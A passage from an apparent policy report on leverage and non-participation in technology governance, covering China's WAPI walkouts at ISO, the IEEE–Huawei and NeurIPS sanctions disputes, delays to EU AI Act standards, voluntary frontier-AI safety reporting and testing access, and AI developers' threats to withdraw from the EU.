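The first of two walkouts came in February 2005, after ISO had moved WAPI to a slower track. *China walks out of wireless LAN security talks* (Mannion, 2005) reports that the Chinese delegation left a working group meeting in Sulzbach, Germany, and accused ISO of favouring 802.11i. More meetings followed that year, in Geneva, Beijing and elsewhere, and the heads of ISO and IEC eventually put WAPI and 802.11i on parallel fast-track ballots. Voting on the WAPI draft ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006 (ISO/IEC, *Specifications for Enhanced Security*, 2005).

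So China got equal treatment in the procedure, and the Sulzbach walkout may have helped. ISO's leaders had not yet settled how to handle the two proposals, and the walkout showed them that China would not accept the slower track without protest. But more than seven months of talks followed before the ballot, and ordinary argument could have produced the same result.

Both sides lobbied hard during the ballot. The IEEE's working group published detailed arguments against WAPI, and some national bodies complained about the pressure, InformationWeek reported. In March 2006, the members approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. The Chinese industry group behind WAPI accused its rivals of giving national bodies false information, according to CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006).

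The second walkout came that June. ISO had set aside two days in the Czech Republic to hear China's concerns, but the Chinese representatives left early (Fleishman, 2006, *WAPI Walkout by Chinese at ISO Meeting*). Updegrove reported that they complained of "unfair treatment" and accused the IEEE, Intel and others of "amoral behavior". The meeting confirmed the ballot result.

China gained nothing visible from this walkout. Voting had already ended, but InformationWeek had expected the June meeting to show whether the two sides could work some of WAPI's technology into an ISO standard. By leaving, the Chinese engineers may have lost a chance to argue for that.

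In the bargaining model, ISO's loss (L) was small because it already had an approved standard. China's outside option was fairly good because it had a very large home market and said it would keep using WAPI there (Mail & Guardian, *China complains after encryption system rejected*, 2006). Yet China never gave up its ISO membership, so its walkouts were a loud form of what Hirschman called voice. By 2009 it was arguing for WAPI at ISO again, and its delegation wrote in a position paper that 802.11i would not become a Chinese national standard (China National Body).

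### Huawei and the IEEE, 2019

Thirteen years later the IEEE itself shut out Chinese engineers. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to its Entity List, which required exporters to have a licence to send it American technology. The IEEE publishes scientific journals as well as standards. On 29 May it told its volunteers not to have Huawei employees peer-review papers before publication, because reviewers see confidential manuscripts.

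The China Computer Federation, a scientific society, responded the next day that it would suspend cooperation with the IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. On 31 May the American government told the IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publishing, and the IEEE lifted the restriction. Its president later apologised for any miscommunication and wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the restriction had always been temporary.

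The order of events suggests that the boycott played a smaller role in the reversal than some press reports imply. The South China Morning Post, for example, emphasised that the reversal followed a strong backlash from Chinese scientists. But according to the IEEE's president, the organisation was already asking the government for clarification when it imposed the limits, so the federation did not prompt the request, though it may have made the IEEE more eager for an answer.

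The IEEE also had little freedom to concede to the boycott, because the decision belonged to the US government. If the Commerce Department had replied that the law covered peer review, the IEEE would have had to keep Huawei's reviewers out, however many Chinese members it lost.

### Letting American firms back into the room

The same export controls also caused a less visible problem in standards groups. An American engineer who explains a design at a meeting with a listed company might be exporting technology without a licence. The Commerce Department issued a temporary licence for work on 5G mobile standards within a week of listing Huawei, but the Federal Register shows that a full solution took longer.

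In June 2020, a US rule let American companies share some low-level technology with Huawei in standards organisations, but it did not cover other companies on the US Entity List. American firms stopped sharing information where those companies took part, and some standards bodies came to regard the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. A second rule, in September 2022, extended the permission to many more listed companies but left out those listed under certain provisions. The Commerce Department counted more than 400 such additions to the list after June 2020. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

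In July 2024 the department removed some standards work from the export rules altogether. The technology has to be low-level or belong to certain kinds of cryptography, and the standard has to be public or one that the group intends to publish.

The United States changed its own law without being threatened. The law had kept its companies away, and it thought their absence was reducing its influence. The department concluded that the security threat from giving up American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of sharing a little technology. This is good evidence that governments take absence seriously, but weaker evidence of how much damage absence does, because much of the information came from companies and standards organisations that wanted looser rules.

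### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

A dispute much like the IEEE's broke out in March 2026 over who may submit and review research papers for NeurIPS, one of the main scientific conferences on AI, which opens its fortieth meeting in Sydney on 6 December. Although the dispute had nothing to do with assessing AI safety, it is relevant here because Chinese associations again responded to an exclusion with a boycott.

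On 23 March the organisers published a handbook that tied submissions to American sanctions and linked to a broad government database. The database listed dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Two days later the China Computer Federation called on researchers not to submit papers or provide academic services such as reviewing, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

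The China Association for Science and Technology, a much larger body, accused the organisers of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). It stopped accepting applications for funding to attend on 27 March and said it would not recognise this year's NeurIPS papers as representative achievements in its own projects, according to AcademicJobs' *CAST Halts NeurIPS 2026 Funding for Chinese Scholars Over US Sanctions Clash*. The second measure is more serious for young researchers, because their careers depend on which papers count.

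The organisers apologised. NeurIPS (2026) said the link covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers. According to The Transmitter, the organisers replaced the link with one to a US Treasury page listing sanctioned people and companies. The conference now welcomes "all compliant institutions and individuals", so anyone US law bars is still excluded.

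The protests probably worked, since the organisers thanked the community for bringing the issue to their attention. Some of the pressure came from outside the associations. Jiang Nan, a professor at the University of Illinois who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020, declined to review this year, Caixin Global reported. The concession was also easy to make. Chinese researchers supply many of the papers and reviewers at AI conferences, so the organisers could have lost a great deal (a large L in the model). Dropping a restriction that the law had never required caused them only embarrassment (a C close to zero). Under those conditions, even an unconvincing boycott should succeed.

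### Who writes the AI standards

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it checks its own work. In July 2026, China chose the ITU as the venue for its project on methods for testing AI models.

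A seat at ISO/IEC doesn't guarantee influence over EU law. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the two define risk differently. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which a company may read as uncertainty about its own goals, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

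The standards with legal effect under the EU's AI Act come from CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. The European Commission first requested them in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. Each draft goes to the national bodies and the public for comment, at a stage called the enquiry, and the national bodies normally hold a final formal vote. The Commission then checks the text. If it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Companies can comply in other ways, but they must then prove that those ways are sufficient.

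These standards are for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They don't set the duties of frontier AI developers, for whom the EU has a separate code of practice.

The drafting committee, JTC 21, was formed in 2021. Its secretariat is Danish, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. An association of small businesses chairs the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. Seven Commission officials are registered as non-voting observers and advisers. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries.

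Campaigners and the Commission disagree about whom these experts represent. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) describes a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Of 143 members, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55 percent. Almost a quarter of those represented American companies. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of respondents. Some consultants may have called themselves independent, and people who answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness may not be typical of the committee. The official membership list doesn't give professional affiliations, so it can't be used to settle the disagreement.

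The EU had tried to limit foreign influence from the start. In December 2022 the Commission addressed its draft request to CEN and CENELEC and gave a lesser role to ETSI, the third European standards organisation, ActuIA reported. Companies from around the world can join ETSI directly, but they have to go through a national body to take part in CEN and CENELEC. ActuIA links the choice to a wider EU concern about "undue influence" from foreign actors over important standards. If Corporate Europe Observatory's count is right, American companies took part anyway.

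### Late standards and the AI Act

The European standards were due in August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC now aim to finish them by the end of 2026. The first, on quality management, appeared in July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) describes the missing standards as a main reason the EU decided to postpone its requirements for high-risk AI.

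Companies that wanted the postponement therefore gained from the delay, and some companies had experts on the committee that was running late. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry group, argued that the EU should not enforce the rules until the standards and guidance existed. Using the delay as an argument isn't evidence that anyone caused it, and no public evidence shows a company or government deliberately stalling a draft.

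There are strong ordinary explanations for the delay. In 2024 the Commission's research centre, the JRC, blamed the difficulty of agreeing on what new standards should cover. Smith adds that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. He also points out that European standards are often late. The revision of a cement standard, for example, has taken more than a decade.

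Deliberate stalling would be hard to detect, though, because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents inside the organisations, and under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal who took part or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the process more open.

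There is too little evidence to say whether anyone has used a threat to leave, or deliberate delay, as leverage in AI standards work at ISO/IEC and the ITU. The American complaint that Chinese companies tried to shape facial recognition standards concerns the opposite tactic of taking part and writing drafts.

The European committee's experience suggests that delay would be a risky way to gain influence. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a standard could skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). Leaders of several of the projects asked the organisations to restore the usual consensus process and said the decision broke the organisations' own rules, according to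 MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft and that everyone could comment at the enquiry. But if a standard skips the vote, comments from the enquiry can't be addressed until its next version.

The Commission has more leverage over this process than any participant, because Article 41 of the AI Act lets it write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Some academics want it to do so, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Opponents warn in *Joint statement Common Specifications*, on the website of Spain's standards body, UNE, that such specifications would be a serious barrier to trade. The Commission told the ombudsman in February 2026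 that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It had also urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay, and in April 2025 its spokesman had mentioned "temporary alternative solutions" to Euronews. The boards adopted their fast track six months later. They had plenty of other reasons to hurry, but they also knew that the Commission could write specifications without them.

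## Voluntary reporting and testing: what AI developers give and withhold

A manufacturer that ignores a technical standard may lose sales, but an AI developer usually breaks no law by leaving a voluntary questionnaire blank or keeping a new model from government testers. It has no need to threaten anyone because it can just stop answering. Governments have still relied largely on voluntary reporting and testing to find out how risky frontier models are.

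### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents. The framework had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it was not to develop or release the model.

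The companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". They promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company with no outside testers can comply by saying it has none. They may withhold commercially sensitive information if they think the harm from publishing it would far outweigh the benefit to society.

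Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A version of METR's list of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that appears to date from early 2025 shows that nine of the original 16 companies had published one, though some may have done so shortly after the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing.

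Three of the four newcomers (Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI) had no framework either. They may have had little time, since the UK government added the extra signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page only on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. METR found that by December 2025 Nvidia had published a framework and xAI had finished its draft, but the other six still had none. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, reported that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework.

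Companies that met the deadline could still change what they had published. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its commitment to consider pausing with a recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

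The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they publicly explain why. But it makes no exception for what competitors do, so a pause that depends on what competitors do is hard to reconcile with the promise not to release a model that exceeds the thresholds. No one has the authority to decide whether such a pause breaks that promise.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American government institute had tested the model, Google's spokesperson didn't answer, although Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

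That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the campaign group PauseAI published the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. But Google has also said that it gave the institute the model only after releasing it.

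PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* presents the breach as clear, but part of the complaint is weaker. The companies promised to report on their models' capabilities and limitations without saying when, and Google had called the March release a "preview". The letter's requests reflect these ambiguities, since the signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable.

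The complaint about government testing is stronger, because Google had promised to explain how governments took part in assessing its models and did not do so when a reporter asked.

OpenAI also avoided publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. This was probably within the rules, since the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but it means a developer can decide for itself which releases the commitments cover.

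### The G7 questionnaire

The G7's Hiroshima process reporting framework, run by the OECD, gives companies even more freedom. The original version, launched in February 2025, had 39 questions in seven groups: risk assessment, security, public documentation, internal governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society.

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the first 24 reports, which were 9 to 60 pages long. Many of the framework's questions asked whether a company did something without asking how, and the answers were mostly general. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned. Some of the large model developers, which had the most to report, mainly referred readers to documents they had already published.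 The OECD publishes the reports without checking them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first to report, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and Amazon followed in October 2025. By 30 November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports, including second reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not filed any.

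No leading Chinese developer appears on the list either, but that is weaker evidence of reluctance, because the first round was open only to organisations in countries that belonged to the OECD or to certain related AI initiatives.

Companies have little to gain from a good report. Bogen and colleagues point out that customers can't easily tell careful developers from careless ones when some reports cover a single model and others cover the whole company. Companies with weak practices may prefer reports that are hard to compare. Of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework, fewer than half submitted reports in the first round.

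On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a revised version. According to OECD (2026), it is shorter and more structured, covers AI agents, and has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. More than 50 organisations promised to use it, including Mistral, which had still not reported six months later. The OECD adopted Bogen and colleagues' recommendation to have separate questions for each role. They also wanted companies to disclose which parts of a report an outsider had audited, but the OECD's list of changes doesn't mention audits.

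The revision looks more like an attempt to recruit more companies than a concession to Meta or xAI, neither of which is known to have asked for one. The OECD said it wanted to reach "beyond large model developers", especially to smaller companies (OECD, 2026). The number of reports rose from 25 in 2025 to 35 in the first 11 months of 2026. But a government worried about frontier models learns little from a report by RATP, the Paris transport operator. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7's own leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted in June.

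### What testers get to see

Testing a model can reveal things that its developer didn't know or would not have written down, but government institutes depend on developers for access to models. At Bletchley in 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British institute test models before release. But by late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

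Some developers have since given testers more access. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers of its models could use versions without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, and could read the models' written reasoning if needed. OpenAI also showed the British institute how the monitoring system behind its safeguards worked.

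Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had given any outside tester more than three weeks of continuous access before a release. OpenAI's staff were also using the model widely before the outside tests ended, so the tests could inform the public release but not the decision to use the model inside the company.

The table combines the Future of Life Institute's evidence, which runs to 3 June 2026, with the OECD's list of reports as of the end of November. The last column covers the flagship model the index examined for each company.

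| Developer | Seoul safety framework | Hiroshima report | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Yes | British institute |
| OpenAI | Published | Yes | British and American institutes, private testers |
| Google DeepMind | Published | Yes | Private testers |
| Meta | Published | No | Private testers |
| xAI | Published | No | Not specified |
| Mistral | Signed, not published | No, but pledged | No public mention |
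| Z.ai | Signed, not published | No | None |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | No public mention |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No | No public mention |

Developers also controlled much of what the public learned from the tests. Testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish results of pre-release tests, but not of tests they ran on the released model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had the final say over what their own model documents reported about outside tests. Anthropic let testers publish after a review in which it could remove material.

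OpenAI said that government institutes sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private, which is understandable when the findings concern how to make a pathogen. When a model document contains no criticism from testers, readers therefore can't tell whether the testers had none, chose not to publish it or couldn't get the company to include it.

No developer in the index had hired independent experts to check its dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI reported that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

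### A network without "safety" in its name

The institutes set up an international network in November 2024. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

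Britain became the network's coordinator. A British government release, DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network now focuses on how to test well. It later met in Seoul and issued a best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

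The new name may have been a concession to the United States, which had stayed out of two of the network's joint tests. That would fit the pattern in the G7 and New Delhi texts. CAISI, the American institute, hosted the San Diego meeting, and its parent agency, NIST, wrote that the consensus there reflected much of CAISI's own work. But Britain had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, and no American demand for the change is on record. The change also did little to hinder the testers, because better methods are useful whatever the network is called, but agreeing on how to measure a danger does not commit the network's members to tell anyone when a model is too dangerous.

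### Thirty days for the American government

The American order of 2 June 2026 lets developers offer the government up to 30 days' access before release and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but pulled back because it might "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The earlier draft had set a window of 14 to 90 days, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), which relays The New York Times. The government therefore reduced its request before any company had publicly refused, citing competition with China.

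The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that participating developers get intellectual property protection and limits on what officials may disclose. It is less clear what officials will do with the models. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing and that the Treasury and two security agencies lead, while NIST is only consulted. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks assessments may build on CAISI's existing work.

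### Who can afford to stop

An institute that tests models only by permission has reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it. In the bargaining model, L is large because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and losing access to one would greatly reduce what the institute knows. The concession, perhaps a milder sentence or an omitted finding, is small by comparison. D, the harm from encouraging others to ask for the same, is also low, because other companies may never learn that the report was softened. All of this favours giving way, and the institute may do so without being asked.

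Testers are documented to depend on companies for access, and often for permission to publish. The claim that they soften their criticism as a result is inferred from those incentives, and there are reasons to doubt it. OpenAI, for instance, reported no financial ties with the British or American institutes, and an institute that approved everything it tested would soon be useless to the company as a reference.

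Withdrawing can also harm a company, though the damage seems limited. Critics publicly attacked Google, and five months after the release it gave the answer it had withheld in April. But Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index despite filing no Hiroshima report and declining to sign the EU's code of practice.

The larger risk for companies is that broken promises lead to laws. California and New York now require large developers to disclose, by the time they release a new frontier model, to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Google would not give reporters very similar information in 2025. The link between broken promises and these laws is inferred, since legislators had many other reasons to act. Britain's response in 2024 points the other way. When Computer Weekly asked about compulsory commitments in view of the missing access, the government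 replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Companies may also find it harder to refuse their own government than an international body. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, says the voluntary American scheme could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. The American government already has other powers. Within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend it. xAI, which has sent the OECD nothing, had agreed a month earlier to let CAISI test its models. Foreign authorities have less leverage, and even the European Commission had to hold talks with Anthropic about access to its Mythos model.

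## AI developers' threats to leave the EU or withhold products

An AI developer can leave the OECD's questionnaire blank and lose little, but it can't lawfully sell models in the EU without obeying the AI Act. A developer that dislikes the Act can lobby to change it, keep particular products out of Europe or leave the market. Companies have often lobbied and withheld products. The one prominent threat to leave over the Act came from OpenAI's chief executive, who took it back within two days.

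### Altman's threat of May 2023

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, Sam Altman was touring Europe and told Reuters (2023) in London that the current draft "would be over-regulating", but that he had heard it would get "pulled back". He told the Financial Times that OpenAI would try to comply, but that if it couldn't, "we will cease operations" (quoted in DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023). ForkLog's *OpenAI would exit the EU if regulation is too strict* reports that he also suggested changing the definition of general-purpose AI systems.

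The Decoder (2023) described Altman's statement as obvious, since a company that can't obey a law has to stop doing business under it. DailyAI quotes him as adding that there were "technical limits to what's possible", which also sounds more like a warning than a bargaining position. But he named a change he wanted while legislators could still make it, so officials had reason to interpret his statement as a threat.

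EU policymakers responded as if OpenAI had threatened to leave. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the internal market, said the rules protected citizens and "cannot be bargained". Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said legislators would not be "blackmailed by American companies". She said that if OpenAI couldn't meet basic requirements on data, transparency, safety and security, its systems weren't fit for the European market. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

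The credibility test explains the retreat. A company that leaves Europe keeps the rest of its business, which it would have had anyway, so its outside option within Europe is worth nothing (O = 0). Let E be what it would earn in Europe before the cost of complying with the Act, and B that cost. Staying is then worth S = E − B, and the condition O − K > S becomes

B > E + K

Leaving the EU would have made financial sense for OpenAI only if complying cost more than its entire European business was worth, plus any goodwill it lost by leaving. The Decoder put that market at more than 500 million customers and pointed out that OpenAI would be leaving it to Google. Complying could have cost more than it appeared to, because copyright owners in other countries might use a European disclosure to sue. Even so, it is hard to believe that the cost exceeded what OpenAI would have lost by leaving.

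The timing also weakened the threat. According to DW, nobody expected the law to take effect before 2025, so OpenAI would not have to comply for about two years. Altman had given no notice and withdrawn no product. The day after his remark, the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said he was optimistic that "reason will prevail". Officials had little reason to assign a high value to p, the chance that OpenAI would really leave.

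### What OpenAI got by lobbying

OpenAI had been more successful with ordinary persuasion. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reconstructs the campaign from European Commission documents. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and raised concerns that the Act would class general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which carries strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

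In the paper, OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and it thought labelling rules would be enough. It asked for exceptions in education and employment so that, for example, a system that drafts job descriptions would not count as high-risk.

The text Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted both the amendment and earlier wording suggesting that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Instead, it set a shorter list of requirements for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported this separate category. The text also exempted systems that merely help people make decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights.

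Like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. This makes it hard to say how much OpenAI's own paper achieved. But the threat to leave achieved very little, because legislators had already reached common ground on the draft earlier in May, before Altman spoke in London.

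The final Act, adopted in 2024, kept the separate treatment of general-purpose models but still regulated them. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, their makers must keep detailed technical documentation, make copyright-related disclosures about training data and manage the risk of harmful uses. Reuters had singled out the disclosure of copyrighted material when it reported Altman's threat, and a version of that provision survived. OpenAI's board also gave lawmakers a new argument for binding rules when it suddenly removed Altman in November 2023. Reuters' *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) quotes the objection that Europe could not rely on "voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders".

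### Keeping one product out

Withholding a single product costs a company much less than leaving the EU. The same condition applies, but E is now only what that product would earn in Europe, which may be very little for a new model the company gives away.

Meta withheld two AI products from the EU in 2024. In June the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the EU, asked the company to delay training its models on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, after the privacy group NOYB complained to authorities in 11 countries. Meta then halted the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, saying that without local data it could offer only a "second-rate experience", according to TRT World's *Ireland forces Meta to halt AI model launch in Europe*. In July it announced that it would also withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which handles images, sound and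 video as well as text. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

Meta attached no specific demand to the July announcement, so it counts as non-participation, though Meta publicly blamed regulators and was clearly hoping they would listen. Meta also limited its losses by keeping a text-only Llama 3 model available in the EU, as The Decoder reported, and by planning to launch the multimodal one in Britain despite Britain's similar data protection law, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Llama was free to download, so European developers who wanted to build on the new models probably lost more than Meta did.

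The delay in launching Meta's AI assistant did the company more harm. The assistant reached 41 European countries in March 2025, in six languages and at first only for text, according to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were already available there. BGR's *Meta AI is coming to Meta chat apps in Europe* lists image generation, voice and file uploads among the features that rivals offered and Meta's European version lacked.

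Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold AI features from the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms, which does not deal with AI safety. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was still unavailable in the EU and Britain in January 2025, more than a month after its launch elsewhere, as an opinion article in Fortune (2025) complained. Sora became available there at the end of February.

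None of these products is known to have launched because the EU changed a law. Regulators can also win concessions from a company that wants to launch. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that before Meta brought its Muse agent to Britain in November 2026, it promised the data protection regulator a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, and talks with the competition authority led to fairer terms for users.

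### How often models arrive late

Individual cases like these make delays look more common than they are. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counted delays across 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared release dates in the EU and Britain with those in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

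Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in Britain. The EU once got the strongest model of the time late. Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus in Europe after a 71-day delay, but European developers could build on the model from the first day. Delays became rarer over time, and companies delayed no public releases in the first five months of 2026.

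The study found 68 delays and non-releases in the EU and Britain combined. It tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially for training on personal data. Models that handle images or sound faced more difficulty than text models. Britain has much the same law, so the study attributes the EU's higher rate to tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI.

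The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This offers the Act's supporters only limited reassurance, because its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and nobody could yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026), who reported the results on 29 June, notes the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers later.

Some delays may also be wrongly attributed to regulation, because public sources on why a product is late include the company's own explanation. A company has more to gain from blaming EU regulation than from admitting that its product wasn't ready. The figures treat every release equally, too, so a minor model withheld for years counts the same as an important one released a week late.

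Headlines about the study were more negative than its results. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) presents the study as evidence that EU data rules are stalling AI adoption. In a 2025 survey by The App Association, a trade group, nearly 60 percent of small European technology firms reported product delays due to regulation, but so did 44 percent of small American ones, according to *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025).

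Withholding products may still have contributed to a change in policy. Markeviciute reports that the EU was considering separate amendments to make its data rules more workable for AI developers. These would address the obstacle that GovAI found most important. Regulators had also clarified parts of the existing law, which GovAI offers as one reason for the decline in delays.

### Refusing the code of practice

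In July 2025 companies had to decide whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Independent experts had written the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to makers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code, and companies that don't sign must show it by other means.

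Meta rejected the EU's AI Code of Practice on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta did not say it would leave the EU or stop selling there.

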